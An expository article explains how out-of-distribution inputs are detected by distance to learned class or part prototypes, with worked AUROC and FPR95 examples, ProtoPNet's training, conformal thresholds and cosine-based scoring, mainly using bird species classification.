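# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by distance to learned prototypes, and why similar classes are missed

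## Unknown inputs and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs of a kind that was absent from a model's training data. Suppose a network has learned to tell 150 bird species apart, and a user photographs a bird of another species. The network still returns one of the 150 names, and nothing in that answer shows the user that the correct name was not an option.

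The cause lies in the last step of the computation. For each known class $c$ the network produces a raw number, the logit $l_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The sum runs over only the known classes, so the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. If the strange bird looks much more like one listed species than the rest, that species can get nearly all of the probability. *CUBE* (2026), a paper on recognising insects, describes how the hardest unknown species may lie close to only a few known ones and can be misclassified as one of them with high confidence.

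Adding species to a classifier reduces the number it doesn't cover but doesn't eliminate them. Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas, in *Towards Combined Open Set Recognition and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Fine-grained Classification* (2021), cite an estimate of more than 18,000 bird species, and few photographs exist for most classes in such a domain. SpeciesNet, the largest of the wildlife classifiers that Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues discuss in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), was trained on more than 60 million images. It covers about 2,000 species and still misnames any animal outside them. Detecting unknown inputs therefore requires a separate score, computed for each input, that tends to be high when the input is unfamiliar.

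Distance-based detectors compute this number from the network's embedding of the image, a vector of $D$ numbers produced just before the logits. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, write the embedding as $\phi(x) \in \mathbb{R}^D$, and $D$ is 1,024 for one of their fits. Training tends to move embeddings of the same class closer together, so the distance between two embeddings can serve as a rough measure of how different the images are. A detector can then measure how far a new embedding lies from the prototypes, which are stored reference points for the known classes.

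### A new class or a new style

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the classes and the kind of data that the model learned from, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. This definition leaves open which differences from the training data should count. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two kinds. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the set of labels stays the same. Under semantic shift, the classes change, and the true label of the new input lies outside the original set.

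A blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, counts such images as in-distribution (ID). Huo and colleagues give a wildlife example, in which a model trained on daylight photographs receives an infrared picture taken at night. The picture looks nothing like the training data, but it shows a known species, so a system that rejects it is wrong.

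Whether an input is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on what the detector is meant to find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains this for data in the form of networks, such as molecules. An input of a known class from a new source is ID if the detector is meant to find new classes, but OOD if it is meant to find new sources. According to Yang and colleagues, most research on images is about detecting new classes. In that sense, an OOD input is one whose true class was absent from training.

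The two shifts are hard to separate in practice. New classes bring new images, so a semantic shift always changes the inputs too, and many tests add a change of style unrelated to class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, that has to reject pictures from Places, a collection of scenes. Both the classes and the look of the images differ, so a good result does not show which difference the detector picked up. Treating some species in a single bird collection as unknown gives a cleaner test, because the known and unknown birds come from the same source.

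Researchers use the names for this task differently, so a held-out bird species carries a different label in different papers. Yang and colleagues define novelty detection as deciding only whether an input is known or new, while open-set recognition also requires the right class for a known input. They say OOD detection has the same two requirements as open-set recognition and differs mainly in how researchers test it. Open-set tests split the classes of one dataset, while OOD tests bring in other datasets. Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas instead separate the terms by meaning, using "OOD detection" for rejecting invalid inputs, such as a car, and "open-set recognition" for marking a valid but unknown bird. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in another survey titled *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "novelty detection" for unexpected inputs within a familiar context and "OOD detection" for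 those in wholly unfamiliar contexts.

The confusion over names does limited harm. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both traditions on both kinds of test, and those that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other. Huo and colleagues also compared open-set and OOD methods with each other in 2025. Evidence published under either name is therefore relevant to detecting the unknown bird.

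### From a score to a decision

A score alone decides nothing; somebody has to choose a cut-off. Cai and colleagues write the common rule as

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } S(x) > \tau, \text{ otherwise accept it,}$$

where $S(x)$ is the score, with larger values meaning less familiar, and $\tau$ is the threshold. An accepted image keeps the class name that the classifier gave it. A rejected one might go to a human expert.

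The designer can set the threshold $\tau$ using ID data alone. This takes a set of known-class images held out of training, whose scores are computed and sorted from lowest to highest. With 1,000 such images, setting $\tau$ at the 950th score accepts 95% of them. If the images in use resemble the held-out ones, about one known bird in twenty will set off a false alarm, and the designer knows this rate before any unknown bird appears. The procedure doesn't control how many unknown birds the detector misses, because their scores were not used to choose $\tau$.

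Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that benchmarks often choose the best separating threshold for each OOD dataset, whereas a deployed system needs one threshold for everything it will meet. They recommend setting it on ID data, or on a separate OOD set that the final test does not use.

Lee and Kang tested what happens when known OOD examples are used to fit the score itself as well as the cut-off. They fitted detectors on half of an OOD dataset and tested them on the other half, then compared these with detectors fitted only on other OOD datasets. They measured performance by AUROC, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the known data, a linear fit on the embedding reached 94.5% when fitted on half of the test dataset and 74.7%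 when fitted only on other datasets. A score that used no OOD data reached 80.8%, so most of the apparent gain came from recognising a particular dataset. With ImageNet, the fitted detector kept a small advantage on unseen datasets, 91.7% against 89.1%. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation set did not reduce performance in either case. Using a little OOD data therefore need not give misleading results, but a score with many fitted parts can perform much better in testing than in use.

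### AUROC and FPR95 worked out by hand

Take ten test images with these scores, where a higher score means less familiar:

- five known birds (ID): 1, 2, 3, 4, 9
- five unknown birds (OOD): 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. AUROC can be computed by hand by pairing every unknown bird with every known one and finding the fraction of pairs in which the unknown bird scores higher, with ties counted as half.

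| Score of the unknown bird | Known birds with a lower score | Decision at threshold 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | accept (error) |
| 6 | 4 | accept (error) |
| 7 | 4 | accept (error) |
| 8 | 4 | accept (error) |
| 10 | 5 | reject |

The middle column adds up to 21. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, so AUROC is 21/25, or 84%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Ninety-five per cent of five birds is 4.75, so the detector has to accept all five known birds, and the lowest threshold that allows this is 9. Four of the five unknown birds score 9 or less, so FPR95 is 4/5, or 80%.

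The same ten numbers yield an AUROC that many people would call decent, but the detector misses four of the five unknown birds because one known bird scores 9. AUROC is the average, over the known birds, of the share of unknown birds that score higher. That share is 100% for the known birds at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and 20% for the one at 9, so AUROC is (4 × 100% + 20%) / 5 = 84%, and one bad case among five lowers it only to a limited extent. FPR95 depends only on the known bird at the threshold, which is the one at 9, so it is 100% − 20% = 80%. If that bird had scored 4.5, AUROC would have been 100% and FPR95 zero. In a test with thousands of images, no single image has this much effect, but the least typical twentieth of the known images does, because it determines how high the threshold must be.

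Papers differ on which class they count as positive when reporting the false positive rate (FPR). Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count ID images as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, also sets its threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and then reports the share of normal cases above it. For the ten birds, this reversed measure requires a threshold just under 5, which catches every unknown bird and wrongly flags one of the five known ones. The same scores therefore give an FPR of 20% instead of 80%.

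The distance between AUROC and FPR95 is no accident of a short list. Suppose that ID and OOD scores both follow bell curves of equal width, and that the centres of the curves lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and 1.645 is the point below which 95% of it lies. For FPR95 to fall to 5%, $d$ must reach 3.29, and AUROC is then already 99%. An AUROC in the eighties, under the same assumption, goes with a detector that accepts between about 44% and 67% of the unknown inputs.

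Published results can be compared with this calculation. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. ODIN is a score that Liang, Li and Srikant derived from the softmax probabilities. The OOD images came from Tiny ImageNet (small object photographs), LSUN (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). In 2021 Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas applied ODIN to birds, training on 150 species and holding out 50. They tried it first on whole images and then on a combination of the whole bird, its head and its torso. None of these scores is a distance to a prototype, but the two measures are related in the same way for any score.

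| Known data and OOD data | Source | AUROC | FPR95 expected from equal bell curves | FPR95 measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 99.1% | 4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 97.9% | 11% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 89.9% | 44% | 50.9% |
| 150 bird species, 50 others (combined parts) | Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas | 86.6% | 53% | 66% |
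| 150 bird species, 50 others (whole image) | Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas | 76.9% | 73% | 81% |

The simple model fits the easy cases almost exactly but overestimates how well the detector does on the hard ones. That would happen if the scores of the known images were more spread out than those of the unknown images, or had a long tail, like the known bird that scored 9. For the held-out birds, even the better detector accepted two in three unknown images as known.

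Newer work also shows that AUROC and the false positive rate are only loosely related. In the 2025 wildlife tests of Huo and colleagues, two detectors had nearly equal AUROCs on the African animals, 92.9% and 93.5%, but their false positive rates were 28.7% and 14.4%. The two measures can even disagree about which test is easier. *TriScore* (2026) includes tests with held-out classes in which the simplest score, the highest softmax probability, had a better AUROC on a split called CIFAR-6 than on one called CIFAR-50 (85.5% versus 80.5%), but a worse false positive rate (70.4% versus 54.9%).

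## What a prototype is

A prototype is a vector in embedding space that represents a class, part of a class, or a typical piece of an image. Researchers use the word for several kinds of vector, which they obtain in quite different ways.

The simplest is the average of a class. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) describes a method for learning new classes from a handful of examples. The method passes every labelled example of class $c$ through the network and takes the mean of the embeddings:

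$$m_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{x \in S_c} \phi(x)$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of examples of the class and $|S_c|$ is their number. The class probabilities for a new image come from a softmax over its distances $d$ to the means:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{-d(\phi(x),\, m_c)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(\phi(x),\, m_j)}}$$

The class with the closest mean gets the highest probability. Training adjusts only the network, but the means change with it because each is an average of the network's embeddings.

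A prototype can also be a free vector that training adjusts directly, like the network's weights. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on recognising aircraft in radar images, traces this idea to learning vector quantization, an early method that keeps one or more prototypes per class and refines them on the data. Methods from that period often relied on hand-designed features. *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (2018) instead trained several prototypes per class together with a convolutional network, which builds its features by sliding small filters across the image. To curb overconfidence on unseen classes, it added a "prototype loss" that makes the known classes more compact by pulling each embedding towards the prototype of its own class.

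A part prototype represents a piece of an image, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known network of this kind, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It gives each class several prototypes and adds up the evidence from all of them.

In an image-and-text model, a prototype can come from a written phrase instead of pictures of the class. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures so that matching pairs get similar embeddings. The text network turns the phrase "a photo of an American goldfinch" into a vector in the same space as the image embeddings, and that vector can serve as the prototype for the species. *Visual and Semantic Prototypes-Jointly Guided CNN for Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (2019) uses an older kind of semantic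 prototype, which describes a class by its attributes, alongside visual prototypes learned from images. CLIP complicates the idea of an unseen class, because a species that the user leaves off the list of classes may well have appeared in CLIP's training data. Lu and colleagues treat detection with large pre-trained models as a separate category, partly because the definition of OOD is changing with them.

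### Prototypes and exemplars

An exemplar is a single training example that the system stores unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) keeps the embeddings of the training set, scales each to length 1, and measures the distance from a new embedding to the $k$-th nearest of them. Using class means instead requires far fewer comparisons. The two approaches coincide when a class has only one example, as *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out, because that example is its own mean.

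With more examples, averaging can lose information. Suppose that the males of a species have embeddings near 0 along some axis and the females near 10. The class mean is then 5, where no bird of the species lies. An unknown bird at 5 is at distance 0 from the prototype but 5 from the nearest exemplar, so the distance to the prototype doesn't reveal that the bird is far from every known example. Two prototypes, one at 0 and one at 10, would solve the problem in this case.

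A prototype can also be an exemplar. *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (2020) selects its prototypes directly from the training set, so each one is an exemplar that represents many others.

The numbers of stored vectors differ widely. CUB-200-2011, or CUB for short, is the bird collection that most work on part prototypes uses, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species. If half of the photographs serve for training, the counts are roughly these:

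| What the system stores | Where the vector comes from | Vectors for 200 species |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | average of the training embeddings | 200 |
| Trained vectors | adjusted together with the network | 200 or a small multiple |
| Part prototypes (ProtoPNet) | trained, then replaced by a real image patch | 2,000 |
| Class-name embeddings | text network applied to the name | 200 |
| Exemplars | every training embedding, unchanged | about 5,900 |

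### ProtoPNet step by step

In ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues resize each bird photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, and the convolutional layers turn it into a 7 × 7 grid with a vector of $D$ numbers at each position, where $D$ is 128, 256 or 512. These 49 vectors, called patches, are embeddings of small regions of the image. ProtoPNet measures distances from them, whereas a class mean summarises whole images.

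Each prototype $q_j$ also has $D$ numbers. For every patch $z$ and every prototype, the network computes the squared L2 distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers:

$$\|z - q_j\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} (z_i - q_{j,i})^2$$

With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, one photograph requires 49 × 2,000 = 98,000 such distances.

The network then converts distance into similarity and keeps the largest value over the patches:

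$$s_j = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\|z - q_j\|_2^2 + 1}{\|z - q_j\|_2^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. In one of the paper's examples, a patch of a clay-colored sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species, while the highest similarity to a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow is 1.447. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, those values correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The curve is almost flat at larger distances, where squared distances of 10 and 20 give similarities of 0.10 and 0.05. But a larger distance always means a smaller similarity, so ranking images by their closest match gives the same order whether the match is measured by distance or similarity.

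Taking the maximum leaves one number per prototype, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the picture. The final linear layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up to give the logit of each class:

$$l_c = \sum_j w_{c,j} \, s_j$$

In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head contributes a similarity of 6.499 and the wing 4.392 to the correct species' score. Softmax turns the species scores, or logits, into probabilities.

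Training has three stages. In the first, the network's layers and the prototypes change together so as to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{CrsEnt}_i + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep},$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the added terms. The cross-entropy $\text{CrsEnt}_i$ is large when the correct class of image $i$ gets a low probability. The clustering and separation losses are

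$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{j \in Q(y_i)} \min_{z} \|z - q_j\|_2^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{j \notin Q(y_i)} \min_{z} \|z - q_j\|_2^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the class of image $i$, $Q(y_i)$ is the set of prototypes that belong to it, and $z$ runs over the patches of the image. If the closest prototype of the right class lies at a squared distance of 0.1 and the closest prototype of any other class at 0.6, the image adds 0.1 to the sum in Clst and −0.6 to the sum in Sep. Minimising the total shrinks the former distance and stretches the latter. The final layer stays fixed meanwhile, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class.

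The second stage projects the prototypes onto real images. A trained vector has no picture attached to it, so Chen and colleagues replace each one with the nearest patch from the training images of its class:

$$q_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \|z - q_j\|_2$$

where $Z_j$ contains all patches of all training images of that class. A person can then look at the photograph the patch came from. The prototype has become an exemplar of a part, one of 2,000 chosen from nearly 290,000 patches if half of CUB serves for training.

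Projection could in principle change the classifier's predictions, but the paper proves that a correct prediction stays correct if its logit exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough margin, no prototype moves far, and some further assumptions about the weights hold. With ten prototypes per class, the paper's formula gives a required margin between 13.9 and 16.2, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

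The third stage trains only the final layer. The weights between each prototype and the other classes start at −0.5, and a penalty pushes them towards zero. As a result, the network relies less on identifying a bird as one species because it lacks the features of another. On cropped CUB images, ProtoPNets reached between 76.1% and 80.2% accuracy, depending on the underlying network. The same networks without prototypes were at most 3.5 percentage points more accurate, and in two of the six cases they were less accurate.

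### No loss marks where a class ends

The three losses are computed only on images of known classes. The separation loss pushes photographs of known species away from the prototypes of other known species. Chen and colleagues show a prototype whose nearest patches are all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. Such a stripe is useful if it distinguishes these warblers from the other 199 known species. A similar stripe on a species outside the collection would not affect the loss.

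The softmax over squared distances to class means also ignores how far an embedding is from all the prototypes, because it depends only on the differences between those distances. If there are two classes and an embedding lies at squared distances of 1 and 5 from their prototypes, the closer class gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%. An embedding at squared distances of 101 and 105 gets the same probability. The cross-entropy loss is therefore the same for both embeddings, although the second is much farther from both prototypes.

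Some methods constrain the absolute distance. The prototype loss in convolutional prototype learning pulls the embeddings of known classes towards their prototypes. SIREN, which Lu and colleagues group with the prototype-based methods, gives each class a direction and a concentration $\kappa$ that describes how tightly its embeddings gather around that direction. CIDER adds a loss that spreads the prototypes apart. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) goes further and learns a distance threshold for each prototype, with one yes-or-no classifier per class. But when the only negative examples are the other known classes, training places the threshold where it separates the known classes from each other, and an unseen species can still fall within it.

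Distance to a prototype can help detect unknown inputs because a compact class leaves empty space around it. The width of that space is a by-product of training on the known classes, and none of ProtoPNet's losses train the network to place unknown birds there.

### What the learned parts show

The losses also don't determine which parts the prototypes represent. The clustering loss takes a minimum over the prototypes of a class, so it is low as long as each image closely matches one of them, wherever the other nine are. Cross-entropy encourages all ten to match something in their class, but it doesn't encourage them to match different things.

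Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, examined the prototypes learned by a ProtoPNet to prepare for a test with held-out birds. The model classified 75.9% of the CUB test images correctly. Five of its ten prototypes for the western grebe showed the neck. Those for the red-breasted merganser included repeated views of the neck and of the background, some from the same training image. The matches were also unstable. When the researchers cropped a test photograph to the grebe's head, two of the three nearest prototypes belonged to other species.

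The same group built artificial images with known parts. In one set, each of three classes consisted of two solid shapes that occurred in no other class, and the network had two prototypes per class. Both prototypes learned similar content instead of one shape each, because a single shape identifies the class and the network did not need the other to classify correctly. In another set, where classes shared shapes, all the prototypes of one class lay on the background, yet test accuracy remained high. These experiments are the clearest evidence that redundancy follows from the training objective, since artificial images remove the clutter and variety that might explain it in natural images.

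Fifteen people then judged prototypes from ten everyday classes of ImageNet-30, a 30-class image collection. The researchers avoided birds because judging them requires expertise. Participants could name the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, but only 27% of the prototypes counted as fully useful for identifying it. For ProtoTree, a variant that arranges a much smaller set of prototypes in a decision tree, the figures were 55% and 20%. The results on redundancy are less informative because, as the researchers acknowledge, participants may have marked a prototype as non-redundant only because it made no sense to them. Fifteen people and ten easy classes also provide limited evidence about birds.

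A larger study, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023), supports the concern. In it, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged six part-prototype methods on birds, cars, and cats and dogs. The workers found 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes acceptable, and 95.2% of those from TesNet, which trains the prototypes of a class to point in perpendicular directions. Workers also compared prototypes with the regions of new images that the network had matched to them. They judged only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's pairs to be similar, and 43.0% of TesNet's. So a prototype can show a clear wing while its closest patch in a new photograph shows something else. For a detector, this mismatch matters more than how clear the prototype is, because it makes a small distance weak evidence that two birds share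 a visible feature.

The pictures that people judge may be part of the problem. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the strongest area. Davoodi and colleagues found cases where the strongest area was background but the rectangle included the bird, so they drew closer outlines for their study. *ProtoMask* (2025) addresses the same uncertainty by limiting each visualisation to an object part that a segmentation model has already cut out.

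Prototype quality remained an open problem in 2025. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, makes the number and quality of prototypes one of its four groups of challenges. In the same year Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, measured the overlap directly. Their distinctiveness score is 100% when the image regions that match a class's prototypes do not overlap at all, and 0% when they coincide. A consistency score measures whether a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs. They retrained earlier methods on DINOv2, a large vision model that learned from unlabelled images, with five prototypes for each CUB species:

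| Method | Distinctiveness | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 12.0% | 1.3% | 88.2% |
| ProtoPool (classes share prototypes) | 89.6% | 29.3% | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 81.9% | 58.6% | 90.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 94.5% | 66.4% | 90.8% |

Accuracy varies by less than three percentage points across the methods in the table, while distinctiveness varies by more than eighty, so you can tell almost nothing from high accuracy about whether the prototypes cover a bird or crowd onto one spot. ProtoPNet's scores may understate the original design, since Chen and colleagues built it for convolutional networks, and on DINOv2 its strongest matches often fell outside the bird. The best method in the table, by Zhu and colleagues, does not train its prototypes as free vectors. It removes background patches, sorts the remaining patches of each class into groups of roughly equal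 size, and uses the mean of each group as a prototype. This is the class average again, but computed separately for each part.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the crowding, on theoretical grounds, to neural collapse, in which cross-entropy tends to squeeze all embeddings of a class towards their mean late in training. If every patch of a goldfinch ends up near one point, ten part prototypes that follow the patches end up there too, as copies of the class mean. Jia and colleagues call this a "geometric inevitability" and argue that extra loss terms cannot prevent it, so their method forces the prototypes of a class to stay perpendicular. The pull towards the mean is plausible, but the claim of inevitability looks too strong, because TesNet relies on such loss terms and its prototypes were far more distinct than ProtoPNet's in the 2025 comparison.

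The redundancy also appears with the convolutional networks that ProtoPNet was made for. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) trained ProtoPNet with one such network and found that five of its ten prototypes for the American goldfinch lay on the background. A prototype of foliage is close to any photograph with similar foliage, whatever bird is in it. Lin and Wright measured coverage, which is high when most prototypes lie on labelled body parts and most parts have a prototype, and diversity, which falls when prototypes overlap or concentrate on a few parts. On scales from 0 to 1, ProtoPNet scored 0.443 for coverage and 0.152 for diversity. Their own method penalises matches on the background and ties each prototype to a separate attention head, a component that learns its own pattern of relations between image regions. It scored 0.596 for coverage and 0.427 for diversity, and raised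 accuracy from 76.1% to 81.7%. Accuracy was highest when the penalty allowed 20% to 25% of a prototype's activation to fall outside the bird, rather than none, which Lin and Wright attribute to useful information along the bird's outline.

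## Distance to the nearest prototype as a warning signal

A prototype-based detector reduces all its distances to one number, the smallest. Let $z = \phi(x)$ be the embedding of the whole image and let $p_1, \dots, p_K$ be the stored prototypes (vectors here, not probabilities). The score is

$$s(x) = \min_{k} \, d(z, p_k),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. A large value means that the image is far from every prototype. *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (2021) trains one free prototype per class and uses exactly this minimum as its score. As *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) points out, the score then costs almost nothing, because the classifier has to compute the same distances anyway to choose a class.

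### The algorithm and a two-dimensional example

Suppose a designer is willing to have a share $\alpha$ of known images flagged by mistake. The procedure is:

1. Train the network on the known classes and freeze it.
2. Compute the prototypes, for instance by averaging the training embeddings of each class.
3. Take $N$ further images of known classes, compute the score of each, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
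4. Set the threshold $\tau$ to the score at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new image, compute $z$, its distance to every prototype, and the smallest of these distances.
6. If $s(x) > \tau$, flag the image as unknown. Otherwise accept it and return the class of the nearest prototype.

The images in step 3 have to be new to the system. Training pulls the embeddings of the training images towards their own classes, which makes their scores too low. A threshold based on those scores would reject more images of known classes during use than the designer intended.

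The simplest choice for $d$ is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points:

$$d_E(z, p) = \|z - p\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (z_i - p_i)^2}$$

Imagine an embedding with only two dimensions, three classes with prototypes at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a threshold of 1.5. Three unknown birds arrive:

| Embedding | Distance to (0, 0) | Distance to (4, 0) | Distance to (0, 4) | Score | Decision |
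|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) | 13.45 | 10.82 | 11.18 | 10.82 | flag |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | flag |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 3.04 | 3.64 | 1.12 | accept (error) |

The distance score can flag an input that a classifier would label with high confidence. A softmax over squared distances depends only on their differences, so for the bird at (10, 9) it would give the class at (4, 0) a probability of 99.97%. The distance score flags this bird because its distance to the nearest prototype, 10.82, is far above the threshold of 1.5. The detector also flags the bird at (2, 2), which lies between the known classes.

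The detector assigns the bird at (1, 0.5) to the class at (0, 0). A lower threshold would catch it but would also flag more known birds. If each known class forms a round bell curve and a threshold of 1.5 accepts 95% of known birds, lowering it to about 1.12 raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

### How much the threshold guarantees

With 1,000 calibration images and $\alpha$ = 5%, the rule in step 4 picks the 951st score, one place higher than the 950th that a simple count would give. The score of a new image from a known class is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the sorted list, so it falls at or below the 951st score with a probability of 951/1,001, just over 95%. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn held-out scores into error guarantees. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025)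 uses the same rule to decide when a control system has entered unfamiliar conditions. With fewer than 19 calibration images, the rule can't set a 95% threshold, because the position it gives is beyond the end of the list.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate can be higher or lower. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that it follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $N + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is $\alpha(N+1)$ rounded down. With a target of 5% and 1,000 calibration images, the true rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With 100 images, the range is 1.6% to 9.9%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) warns that ignoring this variation makes estimates of the false-alarm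 rate too confident. A designer who needs a stronger guarantee can follow *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) and choose a more cautious threshold, which keeps the rate below the target with, say, 99% probability but lets more unknown birds through.

None of this gives the probability that a flagged image is unknown, which also depends on how common unknown images are. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* argues that a score above the threshold reliably indicates an OOD input because ID inputs rarely score that high, but that doesn't follow if OOD inputs are rare too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show unknown species. If the detector flags 25 of them and about 48 of the 950 photographs of known species, only about one flag in three is correct.

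### Cosine distance and the von Mises-Fisher model

Cosine distance compares directions and ignores lengths:

$$d_{\cos}(z, p) = 1 - \frac{z \cdot p}{\|z\|_2 \, \|p\|_2}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a prototype method called CTM, which averages the raw embeddings of each class, scales the means to length 1, and scores an image by its highest cosine similarity to any of these means.

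The choice of distance measure can reverse a ranking. In the two-dimensional example, the prototype at (0, 0) has no direction, so we exclude it when computing cosine distance. The cosine distance to the nearest remaining prototype is 0.26 for the bird at (10, 9) and 0.29 for the bird at (2, 2). The bird at (10, 9) is therefore slightly closer to its nearest prototype by this measure, although it was much farther by Euclidean distance.

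A probability model explains when angles are the right thing to measure. If the network scales every embedding to length 1, all embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, and the von Mises-Fisher distribution plays the role there that the bell curve plays in ordinary space. For a class with a prototype $p_k$ of length 1, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, the paper that introduced CIDER, write the density as

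$$f_k(z) = C_D(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, p_k \cdot z}.$$

As in SIREN, $\kappa$ is the concentration of the class, and $C_D(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln f_k(z) = \ln C_D(\kappa) + \kappa \, p_k \cdot z.$$

Both vectors have length 1, so $p_k \cdot z$ is the cosine of the angle between them. If all classes share the same $\kappa$, the first term is the same for every class, and the class with the highest density has the highest cosine similarity. For that class, the logarithm equals $\ln C_D(\kappa) + \kappa(1 - s(x))$, where $s(x)$ is the smallest cosine distance. Flagging an image when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold is therefore the same as flagging it when its density under every known class is below a corresponding threshold. Ming and colleagues train with $\kappa = 10$, which makes the density at 60 degrees from a prototype about 1/150 of its peak.

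The link to Euclidean distance is short. For vectors of length 1,

$$\|z - p_k\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\, p_k \cdot z,$$

so the two distances rank images identically. Inserting this into a round bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ gives a constant times $e^{p_k \cdot z / \sigma^2}$, which is a von Mises-Fisher density with $\kappa = 1/\sigma^2$, up to its scaling. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) points out this proportionality too.

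The derivation assumes that all classes share the same $\kappa$ and that only the class with the highest density counts. If one class is tight and another loose, as SIREN allows, the same cosine similarity gives different densities. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) adds up the densities of all classes, which gives the density of the known data as a whole. With $\kappa = 10$, an embedding that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to two prototypes gets twice the density of one that has 0.6 to a single prototype and is far from the rest, while the nearest-prototype score is the same for both. The sum therefore makes an unknown species that falls between two known ones harder to detect.

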